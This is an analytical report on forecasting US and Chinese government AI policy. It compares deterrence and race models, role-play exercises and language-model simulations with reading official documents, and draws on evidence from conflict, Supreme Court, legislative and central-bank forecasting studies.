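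IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the forecast from the recommendation. The forecast is that China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence to avoid losing its power, that the United States would back down to avoid a world war, and that the United States will therefore not build superintelligence unilaterally. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. Someone can accept the recommendation and still doubt the forecast, because the forecast is right only if every step in it is. If China had a 70% chance of acting and the United States then had a 70% chance of backing down, the threat would stop an American bid only 49% of the time.

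Critics doubt both links. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could do the necessary damage without nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence would require: limits that both sides understand and can monitor, the means to carry out an attack, and leaders willing to order one. Governments may also fail to develop the means in time.

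The most difficult condition is that AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage them. Projects could become too secure for this as developers improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening to hit data centres with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

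Covert sabotage also makes the forecast hard to check. If an American training run failed, outsiders might not know whether China had interfered or the engineers had made a mistake. If the run succeeded, defenders of the forecast could say it was not yet a serious bid for dominance.

### Which government acts would count against these models?

A forecaster can make the models easier to check by writing down in advance an act that each one rules out.

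| Model | Act that would count against it | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A government slows its developers although it believes its rival is accelerating | What counts as evidence of the belief |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | The same act, unless doom is certain | Each side's estimate of doom |
| Armstrong and colleagues, with public information | A government loosens its safety rules while its known lead is growing | How to measure the lead |
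| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | A government far behind its rival deploys a risky system before catching up | How far is "far" |
| Stafford and Trager | Two governments avoid a race for a very valuable technology although the gap lies outside the range | The range |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The United States builds superintelligence alone and no rival stops it | What counts as superintelligence |
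| Root, basic game | The United States and China both stop interfering with each other's AI programmes | Whether export controls count as sabotage |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is left out because its players are firms. In its model, competitors always deploy before the date that would be best for everyone. If governments behaved like those firms, none would wait until that date.

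Governments have done nothing close to most of these acts, so the models have hardly been tested. The American executive order of June 2026, which rejected licensing and set up voluntary testing, is compatible with all of them. A government in a Prisoner's Dilemma would act this way, but so would a government in a coordination game if it distrusted its rival. A verified agreement between Washington and Beijing would be more informative, because in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma each side would cheat as soon as the other could no longer check, while in a coordination game the agreement could survive with little enforcement.

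Modellers can fairly reply that they never meant to forecast. Abraham and colleagues say they use their model to explore incentives and identify ways for policymakers to influence them. Armstrong and colleagues consider their simple model enough for useful insights. Models can serve these purposes well. For example, the calculation of *g*/*c* shows that either more evidence of danger or more evidence of a rival's restraint can persuade a government to restrain itself.

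The defence is weaker when people use the same models to predict what will happen. Abraham and colleagues forecast that if Washington and Beijing both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, both will prioritise acceleration over reducing risk. The defence doesn't apply at all to the descriptive part of MAIM because, according to IAPS, Hendrycks and colleagues presented deterrence as the default state of affairs as well as something to strive for.

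### When a label replaces the payoffs

Unlike race games, archetypes don't use payoffs. A 2025 scheme uses three archetypes to estimate whether global governance will keep up with AI. In *adaptive governance*, institutions respond quickly after a crisis. In *structural inertia*, they are slow and fragmented. In *bifurcated governance*, some regions choose precaution while others compete. The scheme builds on the AI 2027 scenario of technical progress and uses conditional probabilities to make the estimate.

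These labels help organise a discussion, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against them. The European Union's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act could fit any of the three. The delay itself looks like inertia, moving the deadlines because the technical standards were late looks like adaptation, and keeping a binding law while the United States relies on voluntary testing looks like bifurcation. Bifurcation also describes a relationship between regions, so a forecaster can't assign it to one government and use it to predict what that government will do.

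To make an archetype testable, a forecaster has to attach a deadline and a probability to it. Suppose an adaptive government has a 60% chance of passing a binding rule within a year of a serious AI accident, and an inert one has a 15% chance. If we start out thinking a government is equally likely to be either type and it passes a rule in time, the chance that it is adaptive rises from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 32%. One failure to act is moderate evidence against the adaptive label, and several would be strong evidence.

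The test also requires an accident, and the forecaster must say beforehand which kinds count. Otherwise someone who believes in adaptive governance can explain every quiet year by saying the crisis has not come yet. Even if we learn that a government is adaptive, we still don't know whether it will respond with a licensing law, a subsidy or a takeover. A label like "racing power" is worse in this respect, because it fits both subsidising private labs and nationalising them.

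### People playing governments

People can also act out a model to find out what it implies. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. In each turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its spending on AI research without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results using each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

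*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Races were common, and companies usually sided with their own country's government. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. A losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but it did not deter teams from racing. Government policy was mostly slow and reactive. Players found it easier to nationalise companies in China and to form public-private partnerships in the United States.

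Some of these patterns may come from the rules. The game is about a race, which would encourage players to race, and limiting each team to two policy actions a turn would tend to make governments look slow, whoever was playing them. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from an independent expert who questioned the three senior facilitators about what they remembered. Their answers can't show how often a given event occurred. In the version published in the journal *Futures* in 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the exercise as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", although they also consider it useful for exploring plausible futures.

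The players probably started with archetypes of governments already in mind. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a president of one party and a president of the other, so their portrayal of the Chinese leadership deserves even less trust. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China might reflect players' beliefs about authoritarian states more than the actual situation in Beijing, which already has other ways to direct its labs.

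The facilitators were asked about lessons for decision-makers, recurring storylines and changes in their own views, but not about how the games compared with what governments later did. A forecaster could begin that comparison now, because the last game took place in July 2024. In 2026 Trump refused to nationalise the labs and showed interest in a "partnership" or shares, which fits the pattern of American players in the games. This is weak support, because Washington had worked through contracts and partnerships for decades, and a forecast from base rates would have been much the same.

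In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on how to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario in which they learn about a Chinese "moonshot" programme and then receive a request for support from an American company that claims to have reached AGI. Participants discussed whether the technical claims were true and how the government could build the expertise to judge them. They also wanted a framework for working with AI companies.

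This suggests that Washington would try to verify such a claim before deciding what to do with the company. A seizure before any verification would be evidence against that prediction. But participants in a facilitated discussion can spend an hour on the quality of the evidence without facing an election, a falling stock market or a president who has already made up his mind. In simulated interaction, a closely related method, people play the parties to a real conflict to forecast its outcome, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. Intelligence Rising and the RAND exercises use invented futures, so their results can't be checked in this way.

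### Language models playing governments

Language models can play thousands of such games cheaply, and researchers have begun to use them as stand-ins for leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. A forecaster who assumed real leaders behave the same way would have to rule out any retreat, but Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba in 1962. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

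Comparing language models with human players is a partial check. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared them with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions, which are what a forecaster usually needs to predict. The experts were also playing the role of a government, so even close agreement would show only that a model can replace human players.

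Testing the models on real decisions is hard. A language model asked to play Kennedy in October 1962 was trained on many accounts of what he did, so it can give the right answer by reproducing those accounts. A fair test would use decisions governments made after the model's training data ends, record each prediction before the decision, and compare the prediction with a base rate.

Even a successful test would not show whether reading official sources or modelling governments works better. A language model playing the Chinese government was probably trained on Chinese plans and speeches as well as foreign theories about what China wants, and researchers can't easily tell which of them produced its answer. They could run the same game twice, giving the model only official texts in one version and only a list of goals and options in the other. But what the model learned in training would still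 affect both results, making the difference between them harder to interpret.

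## Which method wins when both forecast the same decisions?

We found no direct test on AI policy, but researchers have compared similar methods on other decisions: how conflicts end, how the US Supreme Court rules, which bills become law and when a central bank changes interest rates. Each comparison uses substitutes for both reading official sources and modelling governments, and some of the substitutes are poor.

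### Eight conflicts

In Kesten Green's experiments, game theorists stand in for modelling, and experts and students who read a short description of a conflict stand in for reading. The conflicts resemble AI policy because parties with different aims react to one another. But most were disputes over pay or business, and a government was a party to only two.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) gave participants a description of a real conflict, with the names changed so that they would not recognise it, and asked them to choose the most likely outcome from a short list. One of the conflicts was a 1975 dispute in which Syria had dammed the Euphrates and Iraq, short of water, was threatening to bomb the dam. Both armies were on the border when Saudi Arabia called the two sides to a meeting. The options were that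 Iraq would declare war, that Iraq would bomb the dam, or that Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

The lists were short, so someone choosing at random would have been right 28% of the time on average. This *chance rate* is the baseline for every other result.

Green also tried simulated interaction, in which students took the roles of the parties and negotiated with one another. Each group's decision counted as one forecast. His doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that 492 people produced 105 forecasts this way, or nearly five people per forecast.

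The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. The experts' results come from *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), in which Green and Armstrong sent the same descriptions to specialists in conflict, forecasting or the subject of the dispute.

| Conflict | Chance | Students | Experts | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
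| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

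The averages cover 354 forecasts by students, 106 by experts, 101 by game theorists and 105 from simulated interaction. The working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), has 357 student forecasts, 32% of them correct, and 102 by game theorists. The game theorists did no better than the students, and neither group did much better than chance. Simulated interaction was the most accurate method for all eight conflicts. Its most common outcome was right in seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was right in three.

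These results surprised people. When Green surveyed 77 people before giving talks on the subject, their median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and student role players 40%.

Game theorists did well on one of the two conflicts that involved governments and badly on the other. Six of eight correctly predicted that Syria would release water, but only one of 17 correctly predicted how the Dutch artists' protest would end. Evidently, we can't tell whether a game theorist will forecast a conflict well just from knowing that a government is involved.

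### Were the game theorists using game theory?

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended Green's first set of results. (This is J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, not the Armstrong who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.) He argued that the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. Green had written to 474 of them, and the 21 who took part were presumably the most interested. Their professional reputations were also at stake, whereas many of the students took part in class and had little experience of role playing.

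Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had recommended role playing, he later worked with Green, and he had arranged for the journal to accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to its reviewers. He also left one of the original six cases out of his main comparison because it involved no interaction between parties. The game theorists had done better than the role players on that case, but leaving it out made little difference to the average.

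A more serious objection is that the game theorists may not have built any models. Green concedes that he has no evidence that they did, but says it is unclear why they wouldn't have if models would have helped. A likely reason is that they worked quickly. About 70% of their forecasts took less than 40 minutes each, which is probably too little time to collect the inputs for a bargaining model like the one Feder evaluated. Green's results therefore show that knowing game theory is little help to someone making a quick judgement, but not that a fitted model would do as badly.

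The test was at least as unfair to reading. To disguise the cases, Green had to remove the speakers' identities and past statements, which contextual analysis requires. An expert on Iraq could not look up how its government had acted on earlier threats, because the description didn't name the country. This may be why experience didn't help. Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts were right 29% of the time, and those with less were right 36% of the time.

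*Structured analogies* come closer to contextual analysis. An expert lists past conflicts that resemble the present one, rates how similar each is, and uses their outcomes to make the forecast. In Green's thesis, experts who did this were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method. The 45% comes from only 60 forecasts, but it suggests that precedents can help even when the forecaster has to recall them from memory.

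Green and Armstrong suggest that simulated interaction did so well because conflicts are too complex for people to think through, since the parties act and react many times and change in the process. Role players don't have to predict each reaction, because they experience it. This makes simulated interaction a kind of modelling that uses people instead of payoffs. A forecaster could use it for a dispute between the Commerce Department and an AI developer, and it would take a few people an afternoon.

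Modelling governments as actors might be less accurate for decisions about AI than it was for the conflicts Green studied. He compiled the lists of outcomes for six of the eight conflicts after they had ended, so he could make sure each of those lists included something close to what had happened. Someone forecasting a live dispute might omit the option the government eventually chooses, as the forecasters of a Hong Kong crackdown did.

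### The Supreme Court's 2002 term

In the best-known contest between a statistical model and human experts, the model used only a few facts about each case. The experts, 83 lawyers and law professors, represented the reading approach. They had the lower court's opinion and could consult the parties' written arguments. The decisions are real acts of government but much more regular than AI policy, because the same nine justices had sat together for eight terms and nearly always had to choose between affirming and reversing a lower court's ruling.

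Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, built the model from the 628 cases those justices had already decided. It used six traits of each case:

- the region of the lower court
- the area of law
- the type of party bringing the appeal
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the appeal challenged the constitutionality of a law or practice

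A computer turned these into a *classification tree*, a series of questions that ends in a prediction. The first question in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse.

The term included two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan, one on its law school and one on undergraduate admissions. The cases matched on all six traits the model used, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. It was right about the undergraduate case but wrong about the law school case. Someone reading the briefs could have noticed a difference that the six traits did not capture, which was that the undergraduate programme gave minority applicants automatic points while the law school assessed each applicant individually.

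Despite such mistakes, the model correctly predicted 75% of the 68 case outcomes, while the experts' individual forecasts were right 59% of the time. For the votes of individual justices, the experts were slightly more accurate, at 67.9% compared with the model's 66.7%.

The experts could do better on votes and worse on cases because some votes matter more than others. If eight justices split evenly, a forecaster who gets all eight right and the ninth wrong has 89% of the votes right but the wrong winner. In 2002 the ninth vote was often O'Connor's. The experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's, and much less accurately than the model did. They were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose views were easy to know.

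The experts did better on cases about judicial power, though there were only eight, mostly concerning technical questions of procedure. In one, the Court had to decide whether a statute's wording prevented a company from moving a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts who forecast the case correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The wording of the law was probably much more useful than ideology for predicting such cases.

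In about two-thirds of their survey responses, the experts rated the justices' policy preferences as important to their forecast, so they did not rely on legal texts alone. Large majorities considered the region of the lower court and the type of each party unimportant, although the model used these as three of its six traits.

The model's win is less decisive than the headline figures make it look. The experts' score rises to about 66% if we take the majority view in each case and leave out the seven ties. Martin and colleagues estimate that a third expert in the tied cases would have given a score of 65%, and the gap between that and the model's 75% could easily be due to chance. The 75% also comes from corrected forecasts, because a bug in the code made the ones first posted on the project's website wrong.

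Martin and colleagues chose the traits mainly because they were available and plausibly related to the Court's decisions, and used a computer to find patterns in the votes. A stylised actor model would instead deduce the votes from the justices' goals. The trees' success is therefore better evidence for detailed base rates than for reasoning from goals.

### Crowds and language models on the same Court

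Later work casts more doubt on the old model. The Court chooses its cases and tends to take those in which it suspects the lower court was wrong, so always predicting "reverse" is a strong baseline. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that this baseline would have been right in 73% of cases in the term that began in October 2024. A slightly simplified version of the 2002 model, retrained on recent cases, was right in 72%.

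Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tried to build a model that would still work when the justices changed. They point out that the 2002 model could not cover the years before 1994 or after 2005 because it depended on one set of justices. Their model used far more traits and was retrained before each term. It correctly predicted 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes from 1816 to 2015. For the 2024 term, it correctly predicted 75% of cases, or 73% when limited to facts known by oral argument.

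People have done better in recent years than the experts of 2002. FantasySCOTUS, a website that combines the public's predictions, was right about 76% of cases and 81% of votes in the 2024 term. This doesn't show that the public knows more than law professors do, because the experts of 2002 made their forecasts before the oral argument, when lawyers answer the justices' questions. Members of the public could listen to the argument, read the commentary and change their predictions until shortly before the ruling.

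Stiglitz trained a language model on Supreme Court cases from 2010 to the term before the test. For each case, the model received information extracted from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the oral argument, and it learned how each justice had voted. It had to finish its forecasts at the end of the oral argument. Results for the 2024 term, as percentages correct, were:

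| Forecaster | Cases | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82 | 74 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76 | 81 |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 75 | 68 |
| 2002 model, retrained | 72 | 68 |
| Always "reverse" | 73 | 65 |

The Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the new model's lead over the crowd is three or four cases. As in 2002, people predicted votes better than the model did but were worse at predicting winners, perhaps because they again struggled with the justices who decided close cases. Stiglitz also cites work by Haim and colleagues, who prompted general-purpose language models instead of training one on the Court. Those models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the previous term's cases, slightly fewer than the crowd.

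The new model's probabilities are also useful, though less so than one of the paper's comparisons implies. The model's Brier score on votes is 0.17, which Stiglitz compares with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of being for reversal would have scored about 0.23, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding overconfidence.

The forecasts may also have benefited from hindsight. Stiglitz used other companies' language models to extract information from the court documents. If any of those models had learned the outcomes during training, their summaries might have contained hints.

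The next term's results won't settle whether reading or modelling is better, because Stiglitz's model does both. It processes the documents in each case, but it also learns from thousands of past votes what each justice tends to want. His separate test of the oral argument is more informative. He trained one version of the model with the transcripts and one without, and the transcripts improved accuracy substantially. The improvement was large for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and close to zero for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. What decision-makers say shortly before a decision can therefore be very useful for forecasting it, but this varies by speaker.

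### Bills in Congress

A mandatory testing law for AI would start as a bill, so this comparison is the closest of the four to AI policy. The text of the bill represents reading. Facts about the bill's political context, such as whether its sponsor belongs to the majority party, represent modelling because they indicate who has the power to pass it. As with the Court, a computer estimated from past examples how much each fact mattered, with no assumptions about what legislators want.

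*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) used nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 (about 3.6%) became law. Predicting that every bill would fail would have been right about 96% of the time, so the difficult part is identifying the few that will pass. Nay trained a model on earlier Congresses, had it forecast the next one, and repeated this through the Congress that ended in January 2015.

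Context predicted a bill's fate better than its text did when forecasts used only the data available at introduction, but text did better with the newest data on each bill. Forecasts that used both were always the most accurate.

The change makes sense. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills they know will fail, and a hopeless bill can be as polished as a serious one. At that stage it is more useful to know whether the sponsor's party controls the chamber. Later, committees rewrite the bills they intend to advance, so a revised text is partly a sign that the bill is still advancing. A forecaster can use that sign, but some of the text's advantage may then come from the bill's progress rather than its content.

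The results may be less useful for a major AI law than for an average bill. Many laws that Congress passes are minor and attract little opposition, and a program can do well by learning to recognise them. Such a program also can't forecast executive orders or export controls, which don't start as bills.

State legislatures provide a second test with many more bills. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) used over a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., to predict which would receive floor action. Text and context each added predictive information that the other lacked, and together they improved accuracy by an average of 18% over a baseline for each state.

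### Interest rates

Central banks provide the only one of these comparisons in which the model resembles a stylised government. The *Taylor rule* treats a central bank as an actor that wants low inflation and steady growth and has one instrument, the interest rate. In the version that the economist John Taylor proposed for the United States in 1993, the rate is:

2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

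The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. If inflation is 3% and the gap is 1%, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 6%. Reading central bankers' statements stands in for reading official sources on AI. Interest-rate decisions otherwise resemble AI policy only weakly, because the European Central Bank (ECB) decides the same question on a fixed schedule and publishes its main goal as a number.

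Jansen and de Haan (2006) compared the two approaches directly in *Does ECB Communication Help in Predicting Its Interest Rate Decisions?*, using 75 ECB decisions from January 1999 to May 2002. They collected 925 news reports of remarks by central bankers and coded each remark as pointing to higher rates, lower rates or neither. For example, they coded an official's September 1999 prediction that the next move would "probably be a move upwards" as +1. The ECB raised rates that November. They then forecast each of the last 50 decisions from either the remarks or economic data, using only information from before that decision.

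Neither approach won. The ECB changed rates in ten of the 50 decisions, and no model gave any of those changes a probability of 50% or more. The highest was 34%, from the models that used remarks, for a rise in April 2000. A model based on remarks gave the best forecast for five of the changes and the worst for the other five. All the models were usually right when rates stayed the same, but always predicting no change would have been right for 80% of the decisions. An earlier draft, *Is a word to the wise indeed enough?* (Jansen and de Haan, 2005), concluded that Taylor rules outperformed remarks, so the ranking is evidently sensitive to details.

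Part of the problem was that the remarks contained few signals. About 81% of the remarks on interest rates were neutral. Three-quarters of those on economic growth were optimistic, and they had little relation to what the ECB did, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Statements did better when researchers added them to the rule. Sturm and de Haan (2009), in *Does Central Bank Communication really Lead to better Forecasts of Policy Decisions?*, used only the statement that the ECB's president reads out after each policy meeting, which the governing council agrees word by word. They made 30 forecasts of decisions from 2005 to 2007, each time using only earlier data. A rule that included the statement generally had a better Brier score than the rule alone. This was a hard test for the statement because they forecast each decision only after economists had published new predictions for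 inflation and growth, which could already have taken the statement into account.

The gain depended on who had coded the statement. Sturm and de Haan had five indices of the same texts, compiled by different researchers, and some differed considerably. The index that a media research institute coded sentence by sentence had predictive value only with a delay of one meeting, so using its latest value brought no improvement. Economists compiled the other indices, and they may have known what the ECB did next when they coded its older statements. That would make the statements look more predictive than they were.

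The two studies differ in period and design, but their results fit the idea that a source's level of authority matters. Remarks by individual officials predicted decisions no better than economic data did, while an agreed statement improved on forecasts made from economic data alone. Neither study goes beyond 2007, and agreed statements may also have become more informative since then. In 2013, the ECB began to say explicitly how long it expected to keep rates low.

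### When does each method do better?

Models did best when they could learn from many similar decisions by the same people. The 2002 model had 628 cases from nine justices who had sat together for eight terms. With different justices and fewer past cases, the same approach did no better than always predicting a reversal. There are very few comparable decisions in AI policy, and the people who make them change with each administration, so a statistical model like this would have little to learn from.

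Reading worked best when the text came late in the process and from the people who would decide, as with the newest version of a bill, the justices' questions at oral argument and the ECB's agreed statement. The experts of 2002 had read plenty, but they had fewer texts of this kind, because the parties wrote the briefs and the justices had not yet asked any questions about the case.

When researchers combined text with other information, the combination usually forecast decisions better than either did alone. This was true for Congress and the state legislatures, and mostly true for the ECB.

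These patterns are tentative, because they come from looking at the results afterwards and the studies differ in many other ways. If they hold, the best method depends on the question. Once a bill on AI testing is before Congress, a forecaster should start with who supports it and give more weight to the text as committees revise it. A forecaster asking whether the US government will take control of the country's AI labs within three years has no series of past takeovers to learn from and no draft order to read. That question looks more like the conflicts Green studied, in which experts and game theorists did little better than guessing and only role playing was right more than half the time.

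The table gives the result for reading first wherever there are two figures.

| Decisions | Stand-in for reading | Stand-in for modelling | Result | Resemblance to AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight disguised conflicts | Experts given a description | Game theorists, probably without formal models | 32% v 31% (chance 28%, structured analogies 45%, simulated interaction 62%) | Some: one-off disputes, but few involve governments |
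| Supreme Court, 2002 term | Legal experts | Six traits of each case | Cases 59% v 75%, votes 68% v 67% | Low: same judges, yes-or-no questions |
| Supreme Court, 2024 term | Online crowd | Older statistical models | Cases 76% v 72–75%, votes 81% v 68% (model trained on texts and votes: 82% and 74%) | Low, for the same reasons |
| Bills in Congress, 2001–2015 | Text of the bill | Political context | Context better at introduction, text better later, both together best | High for AI laws, none for executive action |
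| ECB interest rates, 1999–2002 | Officials' remarks alone | Economic data alone | No clear winner | Low: one instrument, fixed schedule |
| ECB interest rates, 2005–2007 | Agreed statement added to a Taylor rule | Taylor rule alone | Adding the statement usually helped | Low, for the same reasons |

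## Did documents or race models better predict China's AI policy?

China offers a rough test of the two methods on AI policy itself. Its government publishes long plans, and in April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates for what China would do if it were racing towards very powerful AI. Some of those dates had passed by December 2026. The test is rough because nobody turned the plans into dated forecasts at the time. We have to reconstruct what a careful reader would have expected, and hindsight can easily lead us to credit that reader with too much foresight.

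### Targets, instruments and slogans

A Chinese planning document usually mixes targets, instruments and slogans. Targets specify a result and a date, instruments are measures such as subsidies or purchasing rules, and slogans show officials and companies what leaders care about. The instruments are generally the best guide to what officials will do next, because they commit the government to more than targets or slogans do.

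In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. It set the target that foreigners quote most often, which is for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with world-leading theories, technologies and applications. The plan also set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry and promised more complete AI laws and ethical norms. These are large ambitions for an industry, but officials who expected AI to overturn the balance of power by 2030 would probably not have measured success by the industry's size. The plan also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders want now.

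Xi Jinping's remarks at a Politburo study session in April 2025 carried the highest level of authority. The Politburo is the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party. Xi asked for self-reliance, an emphasis on applications, and progress on advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Most of this was slogans, but the emphasis on applications became policy within four months.

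That policy was the State Council's opinions on "AI Plus", issued in August 2025. They set adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for AI devices, agents and similar applications. It is unclear what the percentages are shares of, so officials will have a lot of freedom to decide whether China has met the targets.

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 covers the years to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of short essays by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The plan uses some military slogans about storming fortified positions, but its policy instruments are more useful for forecasting. The state will buy and lease computing power, and a national network will send work to underused data centres. Officials also plan "trigger-based regulation", letting a technology develop and stepping in when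 a concrete risk appears.

Some policy tools were already affecting companies. Charles Sun, another contributor, reports that the finance ministry had proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when officials compare bids. Energy subsidies had reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese-made AI chips. The AI developer Zhipu adapted its models to domestic chips before the plan was final, because large public contracts in effect required it.

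The plan is a limited guide to what the government will do. Ben Murphy says it has many aspirations but few specifics. For example, officials want state-funded projects to share scientific data with companies, but they haven't decided which companies or how much data. China can also exceed its plans, as Jeremy Wallace points out. It added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years, far exceeding its previous plan. The government may therefore do more on AI than a cautious line in the plan suggests.

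### One term, two translations

The most disputed line in the new plan contains the term 通用人工智能, which literally means "general" or "general-purpose" artificial intelligence. Chinese technologists also use it for what Americans call AGI. Two contributors to the same DigiChina collection translate it differently. Paul Triolo writes that the government will "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence, and Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI". She argues that the Chinese term is about how widely people can use a tool, while American definitions usually emphasize human-like intelligence.

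Looking at earlier uses of 通用人工智能, as FBIS did with China's warnings, helps a little. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 had already called for attention to it, and the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the following month, so its appearance in the 2026 plan was not a new signal. In the plan it appears near AI agents and robots, which companies already sell, and neither contributor reports a target or date for it. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention it. Costigan infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

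The verb probably matters more than the noun. Chorzempa finds that officials repeatedly promise in the plan to "accelerate" work on AI, but here they promise only to explore. Even if Triolo's translation is right, this commits the government to very little, so a forecaster shouldn't change a prediction much.

Official translations don't remove the problem. The *China x AI Reference list* (2025) warns that the government's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways, and that machine translation can't show why officials chose one word over another. A similar difference appeared in September 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue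 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Someone who read only the American version might have concluded that Xi now shared Silicon Valley's expectations about superintelligence.

### Is it a programme of adoption or a drive for AGI?

Those who read China's AI policy as a programme of industrial adoption can cite officials' priorities. The targets in AI Plus are for AI use, and much of the Five-Year Plan's section on computing is about getting more work out of existing chips. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments built data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. By one state-backed think tank's measure, Chinese organisations have realised only about 28% of their potential cloud use, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The Five-Year Plan aims to fix this by moving organisations onto large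 public clouds.

This would be a sensible priority if Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is right about how technology changes national power. He argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to spread through an economy or an army, and that the country that uses AI most widely gains more than the one that invents the best model. He also thinks China is behind on use. One reader objected that Ding hardly considers AI that speeds up its own development. If that happened, a lead in models could matter long before other countries had finished adopting existing models.

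There is also some evidence that China is pushing for AGI. Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of the new plan, which he describes as more security-driven than the last one. Officials want to explore building very large computing clusters, and some big banks are aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI developer DeepSeek, says openly that he wants to create AGI, and the government hasn't stopped him.

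Most of this evidence fits both readings. Adoption and AGI need the same chips, data centres and engineers, so a government that funds one also supports the other. The military language isn't decisive either, since Chorzempa finds similar talk of dominance in the American AI Action Plan. The adoption reading better describes what officials say they are paying for. Some companies are also pursuing AGI, which the state tolerates but hasn't made the country's main goal.

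### The Commission's case for a crash programme

By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers in November 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was already "racing towards AGI".

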